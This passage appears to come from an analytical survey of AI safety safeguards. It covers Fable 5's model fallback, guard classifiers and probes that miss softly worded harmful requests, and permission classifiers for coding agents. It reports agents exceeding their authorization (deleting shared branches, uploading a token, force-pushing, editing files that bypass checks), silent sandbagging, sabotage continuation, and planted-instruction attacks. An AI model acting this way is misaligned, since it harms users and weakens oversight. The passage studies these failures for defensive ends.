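Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of ten tests, found that about 8% of Fable 5's tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. It included the fallback answers in Fable 5's score of 64.9, which ranked first. The score is a reasonable measure of what an app user gets, but it partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

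Vals AI, another evaluation company, published results both with fallback answers included and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when fallback answers were included, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If both scores come from the same answers, the difference of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable 5's safeguards flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Opus 4.8 must therefore have received at least 38% of the questions, and at most 44%, because Fable 5 correctly answered nearly 56% by itself.

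The higher GPQA score measures a pair of models, and the lower one measures what a customer would get through the API without a fallback, so neither shows how much science the underlying model knows. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% because few of its questions were in the restricted fields. A customer choosing a model for chemistry would learn almost nothing about this problem from the overall score.

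On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
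| Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work | 17.6% | not given |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The switch itself seems to have lowered Fable 5's score. GPT-5.5 did about as well on all tasks as on those that Fable 5 completed alone, so the tasks that fell back were probably no harder for GPT-5.5. The numbers are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had fallen back, the average for all tasks would be about 21%, but a score of 22.0% implies a share closer to 15%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and switched tasks differently.

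Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on the model because it didn't want Anthropic to keep its private questions.

Retuning also makes these scores harder to interpret, because they reflect the classifiers as they were in June. With refusals counted as failures, the same weights could have scored much higher on GPQA Diamond after August if the new classifier let more of the biology questions through. A reader comparing the two scores might mistakenly think that Anthropic had improved the model.

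### Whether Fable 5 is as aligned as Mythos 5

Anthropic ran its main alignment tests on Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safeguards and found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the launch post, it reasoned that "Fable 5’s level of alignment will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. This is a good argument about the answers that the shared model writes, and most sessions involved no fallback, so the tests of Mythos 5 are informative about most of what people saw.

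The argument doesn't cover the answers that Opus 4.8 writes. The system card is more careful than the launch post on this point and describes Fable's overall behaviour as generally a mixture of the two models. As with GPT-5's router, the rate of any bad behaviour is therefore an average of the two models' rates, weighted by the share of requests that each answers. Testing the two models separately on the same prompts doesn't directly give those rates, because the classifiers decide which requests each model gets.

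Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible because the two models had similar overall scores, though they differ a lot on particular behaviours. The similarity in scores is a separate finding about Opus 4.8 and doesn't follow from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 having the same weights.

| Test without extra safeguards | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused malicious requests to a coding agent | 90.25% | 95.24% |
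| Helped with permitted security requests | 99.64% | 94.84% |
| Followed planted instructions while coding | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Followed planted instructions while using a computer | 0.82% | 7.14% |
| Continued sabotage begun earlier in a transcript | 14% | 1% |

Falling back to Opus 4.8 should therefore help with malicious coding requests, which Opus 4.8 refuses more often, but it should make planted instructions more dangerous. According to the system card, Fable 5 "inherits" the robustness of Mythos 5 to such instructions, but this holds only until the system switches models. If 5% of attempted attacks reached Opus 4.8, their success rate during coding would rise from 0.45% to about 0.78%, and nearly half of the successes would be against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's additional protections reduce the rates to 0.41% for Mythos 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, so switching models would still increase the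 risk, but by less.

When Anthropic later tested Fable 5.1, all the successful attacks in the coding tests and 21 of the 29 in the browser tests were against a fallback model. Fable's classifiers also check the files and web pages that the model reads, so text planted there could in principle trigger a switch to a more vulnerable model.

The last row of the table comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave the models transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. This situation is artificial and may never arise in use. But fallback also makes one model continue a conversation that another has partly written, and the result suggests that models can respond very differently to the part already written. Tests that run each model alone from the start don't measure this.

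Anthropic ran a smaller audit of Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback switched on. An AI investigator tried to elicit misuse in about 440 investigations, compared with about 2,900 investigations in the main audit of Mythos 5. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8, and more than half of the transcripts included a fallback. This is direct evidence that the whole system resists misuse, but the audit didn't cover deception or reckless behaviour, which the main audit did.

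The classifiers made little difference on Anthropic's standard set of harmful prompts, where Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%. The Claude app's system prompt had a larger effect, raising Fable 5's harmless-response rate to 98.51%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%. These refusal rates probably understate the classifiers' mistakes, because a false alarm that ends with an answer from Opus 4.8 isn't a refusal.

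The weakened answers on AI development are a more serious problem for the inference. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the model gave some users worse answers than it could have, without telling them. Researchers call this sandbagging when a model does it on its own, and Anthropic looks for it in its alignment assessments. Tests of Mythos 5 could not have detected this behavior in Fable 5, because Anthropic ran them without the safeguard that caused it.

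## Guard models that miss the requests a model will answer

If Anthropic published the recall of Fable 5's classifiers, the figure could overstate how much harm they prevent, because blocking a harmful request prevents nothing if the main model would have refused it anyway. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a guard flags exactly those 90. The guard's recall is 90%, but users get the same ten harmful answers they would have got without it.

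*Recall on answered requests* counts only the harmful requests that the headline model would answer:

recall on answered requests = answered requests that the guard flags / all answered requests

The guard in this example scores zero. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this kind of recall for seven input screens and found that all of them did worst on the requests that mattered most.

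### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model rewrote each one in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, which differed only in how openly they stated the aim. Two language models checked that the intent stayed the same. Two people then reviewed 100 sets and agreed that it had in at least 97 of them. These reviewers usually identified the indirect version but often confused the direct and blunt ones, so comparisons with the indirect wording are the most reliable.

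The main results are for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight responses to each version of a request and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 requests (52.6%) in indirect wording, 71 in direct wording and 12 in blunt wording. It answered only 60 in the benchmarks' original wording, so most of a guard's score on the unmodified benchmarks comes from requests that the model refuses.

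Karne graded the answers against the original request to check whether the indirect requests were just milder ones that the model is right to answer. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 297 of these, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Human reviewers judged nearly all of the answers they saw to be harmful. The counts come from asking eight times, so a user who asked only once would get fewer answers.

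### What the screens caught

Four of the seven screens were text guards, which read only the request. Two were probes on Gemma's activations. The last, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Karne set each threshold so that the screen flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. The table gives the results for indirect wording.

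| Screen | AUROC | Flagged, all requests | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% | 66% | 24% |

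The screens caught refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The linear probe is a good example of what this does to a system. It flags 43% of the indirect requests and lets 57% through. If its misses had nothing to do with which requests the model answers, the share that gets past the probe and receives an answer would be:

0.57 × 0.526 ≈ 30%

But the probe flags only 21% of answered requests, so the true share is:

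0.79 × 0.526 ≈ 41.5%

That is about 269 requests instead of 194. The probe flags about 278 requests, but only about 71 of those flags prevent an answer. A developer who measured the probe and the model separately and multiplied the two rates would underestimate the number of harmful answers by more than a quarter.

The probe's AUROC of 0.91 doesn't show this, because AUROC doesn't distinguish harmful requests that the model refuses from those it answers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the area under the curve only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, to leave out impractical thresholds. This better summarizes how a guard performs in use, but it still mixes refused and answered requests.

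Ordinary accuracy can mislead even more. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* that Llama Guard 3 correctly labelled 96% of the harmful prompts in their collection but only 57% of the harmless ones. Using a stricter threshold and softer wording, Karne found that the same guard caught 4% of the requests that Gemma would answer.

A looser threshold catches more of these requests but also blocks more harmless ones. WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 requests that softer wording had gotten a model to answer when it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and 39 when it flagged 10%. Few products could block one harmless request in ten. Even at that rate, the four text guards caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average.

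Severity could also explain this pattern, without any effect of wording, if the model answers the less serious requests and the guards flag the more serious ones. To check this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text guards' pooled recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can vary within a category, so this doesn't fully rule out the explanation, but the guards also flagged the same requests less often when the wording was softer.

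The results were similar with a second open model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The exception was gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught refused and answered indirect requests about equally often. Karne ran Gemma without a system prompt and with its reasoning switched off, used only single English messages, and didn't test any commercial product with all of its safeguards. A proprietary frontier model might refuse more of the indirect requests. The rewriting model also declined 29 requests, mostly about biology, so the study provides little evidence about the field in which developers have been most cautious. All seven screens judged the request alone. A monitor that also reads the answer, as Anthropic's deployed classifiers do, has another chance to detect the harm, because the answer to a vague question may describe it in plain words.

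### Explicit wording read as harm

Karne's explanation is that the model and the guards both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne subtracted the model's average activations for harmless prompts from its average activations for harmful ones. The difference is a direction inside the model that roughly corresponds to harmfulness. A request's harm reading is its position along that direction, measured in standard deviations of ordinary harmless prompts.

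In Gemma, the reading averaged 3.1 for indirect requests that the model refused and 1.2 for those it answered. For the 344 unlocked requests, the reading fell by 3.8 from the blunt version to the softer one. Latent Guard flags a request when this reading passes 2.1, which is between the two averages, so it was almost certain to miss the requests that the model answers. A screen that reads the model's internals has access to what the model has computed, including its mistakes.

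The text guards don't share Gemma's activations, but a similar measurement inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 for the same requests. Karne then altered the guard's activations directly while leaving the text unchanged:

new activation = old activation + α × s × e

The direction e is the one in which activations move, on average, when a request changes from indirect to blunt, and s is the average size of that move. Karne calculated both from half of the requests and applied them to the other half. Without any shift, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers. Shifting the activations by half of s along e (α = 0.5) raised this to 91%, and shifting them by all of s raised it to 100%. A shift of the same size in a random direction made almost no difference.

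After Karne removed the part of e that lay along the guard's harm direction, a full step still made the guard flag 85% of requests. A direction calculated from requests that were harmless in any wording raised the rate to 96%. These results are good evidence that bluntness itself influences the verdict, but they come from one guard. A model may also represent harm along several directions, so removing one may not remove all of the guard's information about harm.

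Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had already found that probes can learn the form of harmful prompts instead of their meaning. Probes trained to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but their accuracy often fell sharply on other benchmarks. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B recognised fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar sets. The researchers also edited harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by replacing a bomb with bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these edited prompts.

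Training on more varied data helps only partly. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe on prompts from 29 datasets and reached an AUROC of 0.998. When they held out a whole dataset for testing, the AUROC of five probe designs fell to between 0.81 and 0.92.

Typos can also make a probe miss requests. David and colleagues added about three per message, mostly near the end. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, though AUROC fell by only about half a point out of 100. A typo changes the activations sharply where it occurs, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens. This probe read only the last token of the message, so typos near the end had a large effect. The team then added a short fixed text after the message, on a separate copy of the computation that the user never sees, and read the activations there. This cut the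 loss of recall from 12 percentage points to 0.6.

These few typos mostly left the model's own answer unchanged, so only the probe failed. But in one of the team's examples, with errors in every second word, the model itself answered a malicious prompt. More typos can apparently weaken both the probe and the model's own refusals at once, as indirect wording does.

Better-designed probes are still vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. Kramár and colleagues made their Gemini probes much more reliable on long inputs, but reported that their techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of such attackers.

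### Adding a second guard

Two guards that each miss half of the answered requests should together miss only a quarter if their misses are independent. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven screens, flagging a request if either screen did. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 unlocked requests. Pairing it with WildGuard reduced this to 108, but raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1% to 1.8%. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to flag 1.8% of harmless prompts by itself, it missed 116, so most of the improvement came from accepting more false alarms.

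With the false positive rate held at 1%, the best pair missed 163 requests, slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven screens combined missed 184. Averaging the scores of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard cut the misses to 133, but no other pair's averaged scores improved on the best single guard.

Karne attributes the poor results to shared blind spots, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than chance would predict, but the limit on false alarms seems to matter more. When two guards share a 1% false-alarm allowance, each needs a stricter threshold, so each catches less. Even if the best pair's misses had been completely unrelated, 149 requests would have gone unflagged, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard missed by itself. The guards' common weakness shows up mainly in how poorly each one handles indirect requests, and pairing guards whose remaining errors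 differ can't make up for that.

The misses of gpt-oss-safeguard and the attention probe were almost independent. Both missed 201 of the same requests, compared with the 203 expected if their misses were unrelated. Yet the pair did much worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, because the probe used up part of the false alarm allowance and caught few of these requests.

This helps reconcile Karne's result with a more encouraging one from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a small separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that this pair also did better than a pair of classifiers that used more compute. Anthropic had trained both components for the task, and independence is more useful when the second component is good at the task.

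Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found the same two conditions in a test of screens for agents' actions. Of 560 actions that a screen should have stopped, two language models used as judges each missed 10.5%. Unrelated errors would have left 1.1% that both missed, but the actual figure was 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, yet the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

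n = ln(share that every layer misses) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

The two judges were worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge about 2.1.

The rules were much less useful on unfamiliar material. In a collection about cloud systems and software infrastructure, they missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang's tests also did not include an attacker, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

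### Retraining the guard

Retraining worked much better than stacking. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows recall on those 105 requests and on 24 other sets of harmful prompts, and two kinds of false alarm. The last false-alarm column uses XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

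| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Recall on 24 other sets | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 44% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 46% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 64% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 55% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
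| The same, with harmless requests containing alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 52% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Every version except the original also trained on harmless prompts. In the third row, these were ordinary messages, so almost all the indirect text in the guard's training data was harmful, and the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Rewriting harmless prompts in the same three ways removed most of the resulting false alarms.

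The penalty in the last row discouraged the guard from changing its original verdicts on harmless training prompts. The penalty and the extra harmless examples together halved the false alarms on XSTest. They also lowered recall on harmful requests that use persuasion, from 36% to 23%, which is still above the original guard's 8%.

Karne also tried a more obvious remedy for false alarms, adding 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones from a benchmark of excessive refusals. Recall on the 24 other sets fell from 55% to 44%, which erased the gain from retraining. Many of the added prompts were phrased indirectly, as many real attacks are, so the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as safe. When Karne added the same prompts to a training set that lacked the three wordings, recall on answered requests dropped to 4%.

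The 89% is probably optimistic for other kinds of indirect wording, because the same language model wrote the training and test versions. The rise from 44% to 55% on unfamiliar sets is a better guide to what a developer could expect. Retraining still compares well with loosening the threshold. When the original guard's threshold was loosened until it flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, it caught only 68% of the answered requests and also flagged 11% of XSTest. Llama Guard 3 improved similarly, from 5% to 90%, but the version with the penalty flagged 13% of XSTest. That would mainly affect programmers and security researchers, who use words like those in XSTest every day.

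Huang and colleagues instead propose making false alarms less disruptive. Their guard adds its verdict and a short explanation to the request, and the main model then decides how to respond. A harmless user can still get an answer after a false alarm, so a developer could set a lower threshold for flagging requests. This doesn't help when the guard fails to flag a harmful request, and the main model, which makes the final decision, may also misjudge the request.

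### Specialised subjects

Technical language can hide harm without any attempt to soften the wording. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a request for ways to conceal haircuts is a request for help with misleading accounts. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, tested guards on prompts about finance, medicine and law. They scored them by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

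F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Guard | Finance, medicine and law | Average of six public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.5% | 36.7% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1% | 48.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3% | 68.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 85.7% |

The commercial services missed nearly all the harmful prompts, but WildGuard did as well on specialised prompts as on general ones, so jargon doesn't make every guard fail. Some services may have scored low because they were built for a different task, such as detecting threats and hate speech, and have no rule against misleading accounts. Some labels are also debatable, such as the harmful label on a question about arbitrage betting, which the researchers describe as not always illegal.

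ExpGuard, the team's own guard, gained about eight points from training on specialised prompts. Its test prompts came from the same generation process as its training prompts, so the gain may be smaller on questions that professionals ask. The scores also include prompts that a headline model would not answer. If headline models, like guards, recognise harm less easily in technical language, guard recall on the requests they answer could be lower than these results suggest.

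Separate guards for separate subjects seem to add little. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a system that sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist guards. On familiar data, its F1 for detecting unsafe conversations was 91.5%, compared with 91.4% for the best single guard they retrained on the same data. On two sources that the guards hadn't seen in training, the scores fell to 66.3% and 66.1%, a drop of about 25 points that was far larger than the gain from specialisation.

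## Classifiers that approve a coding agent's actions

A classifier that reads only the user's request can't help much when the request is harmless but the agent carries it out in a harmful way. For example, a user may ask a coding agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), meaning only the copies on their own laptop, and the agent may delete the team's shared copies too. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes one in which an agent deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

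Coding agents used to prevent this mainly by asking the user before running each command. But users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading the prompts. Some users switched them off. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which an action classifier takes the user's place, as a research preview for customers on the Team plan.

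### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets some actions run without any check, including actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's settings always allow. However, it suspends settings that would let arbitrary code run, such as a rule allowing every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such settings is incomplete.

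Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier. Anthropic reasons that programmers can review these edits through version control, which records every change, and that having the classifier check each one would slow routine coding. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier is a language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6, that follows written instructions. These contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logs, and a few exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. The model compares the action with the rules, then with the exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. The instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example,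 "cancel my job" doesn't authorize the agent to pick the job with the most similar name and cancel it.

The classifier uses the same model in two stages. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

Auto mode shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which could bias the classifier's decision, and the contents of files, web pages and command results, where an attacker could have planted instructions. When Anthropic included the omitted material, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users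 had plainly requested.

Removing command results also removes useful evidence. If an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. A different problem arises when the agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, called a *subagent*. The subagent receives the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so everything in them looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it and reviews the subagent's actions when the results come back.

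### Anthropic's figures from March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False positives, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

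The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 but increases misses. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because auto mode would be of little use if it interrupted one action in twelve.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only about nine missed actions out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. A classifier may find those harder to catch too.

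In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but treated consent to something related as consent to the action itself. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushes, overwriting the branch's earlier history, which the user never agreed to lose. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

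### A stress test of ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built a test around this kind of uncertainty. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. The wording ranged from explicit commands to hints, such as a remark that a stale job "could use attention". Some requests named one target and others covered a whole range, and half concerned environments where a mistake would do more damage. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change, and the researchers placed similar but off-limits targets beside the permitted ones.

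Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in auto mode and attempted 253 state-changing actions. Claude Opus compared each action with the answer key, and a human checker agreed with Opus on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| Actions | Unauthorized, allowed | Unauthorized, blocked | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier (160) | 64 | 27 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
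| File edits that skipped it (93) | 51 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| All (253) | 115 | 27 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The edits that skipped the classifier explain only part of the 81.0%. If s is the share of unauthorized actions that skip the classifier and m is the classifier's miss rate on the rest, then:

end-to-end miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m

With s at 51/142, or about 36%, and m at 70.3%, the overall miss rate is 81%. A perfect classifier would still have left a miss rate of 36%. If Anthropic had sent every file edit to the existing classifier, the miss rate would have fallen only to 70.3%, assuming the classifier did as well on edits as on other actions.

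The agent made many of the edits because it couldn't find the command it expected, not because it was trying to evade the classifier. The test environment kept its records in files inside the project folder, so the agent edited those files instead. Deleting an entry from one of these files counted as deleting a stored object, and such edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the storage tasks.

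This makes the size of the coverage gap somewhat artificial. A real cloud storage service doesn't usually keep its contents in an editable list in the programmer's project, so many of these edits would have deleted nothing. The gap matters more for projects whose files define servers or databases, especially if an automated process applies each change before anyone reviews it. Anthropic doesn't seem to have closed the gap. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October study of approval systems, notes that permitted file operations in the working folder still skipped the classifier in Claude Code version 2.1.288.

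The classifier's errors suggest it relied partly on how alarming a command looked. Across all actions, the miss rate was 94.4% when a request named a single target and 77.6% for the broadest requests, although the mix of tasks also differed between these groups. In the higher-risk environments, the false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Overall, auto mode made little difference on these tasks. The same model completed 29.7% of them safely with all permission checks switched off and 32.8% with auto mode.

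More than half of the actions in the test were unauthorized, which is unlike ordinary use. Ji and colleagues say their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only one model and ran each request once. But agents also overstep in more realistic tasks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a later benchmark, uses 69 families of tasks based on documented incidents, known vulnerabilities or the behaviour of real tools. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs. Neither benchmark measures how often real users give such vague instructions, so neither gives a miss rate for everyday work.

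### Auto mode and human reviewers

A classifier with a high miss rate could still be an improvement if the people it replaces miss more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

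| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they had also reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, they would have caught just six more.

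The experiment probably exaggerates how careless programmers are with their own systems, because the testers had no real code or data to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The approval rate in ordinary use, which had reached 97% by August, doesn't show how careless programmers are, because most prompts are for safe commands that a careful reader would approve too.

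The commands were also easier for the classifier than the cases it had struggled with in March, because they were obviously dangerous, while most of the earlier misses depended on what the user had agreed to. The exemption for file edits didn't affect the result, since the test used commands. Anthropic reported no false positive rate for this experiment. The results are good evidence that auto mode catches blatant dangers that a bored reviewer would approve, but they don't show that it does better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

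A comparison of real sessions also favoured auto mode, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so people who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode sessions, that would also lower the percentage with serious harm, even if serious harm was equally common in both modes.

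Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. For those users, auto mode adds a check they didn't have before.

Anthropic also strengthened the classifier before making it the default. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier information beyond the user's messages and the agent's commands, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

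The most striking result in the August announcement mostly reflects the coding models rather than the classifiers that check their actions. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tried 72 attacks that used planted instructions, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, Codex's equivalent. But with no permission checks at all, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while Auto-review seems to have prevented more than two thirds of those that would otherwise have worked.

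Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and Team plans on August 14. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted sessions and a special configuration for health data still started in manual mode.

### Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code compared

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, which restricts the files and networks it can reach. Auto-review uses a separate agent to judge actions that would go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven rejections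 and asked the user after the other three.

The sandbox limits the damage from actions that nobody reviews. It doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones in folders the agent is allowed to change, so an agent that edits a project's record file could escape review in Codex as well as in Claude Code.

The two reviewers also receive different evidence. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer reads the results of earlier commands but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. These checks might help it find out who owns a job or a file, but they also expose it to text an attacker may have planted.

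Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, compared the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an open-source agent whose two-stage checker resembles Claude Code's. They ran all three agents on the 128 requests from Ji and colleagues' stress test and recorded every action that reached a checker. In these runs, the checkers approved 54% of the unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. The table shows what the checkers blocked.

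| Product | Unauthorized actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the checkers distinguished authorized from unauthorized actions to a statistically significant degree, and two blocked authorized actions slightly more often than unauthorized ones. The results are not a reliable ranking of the products, because each checker judged a different agent's actions. The decisions also varied by chance. In three rounds judging the same 24 unauthorized actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, then 10, then 16.

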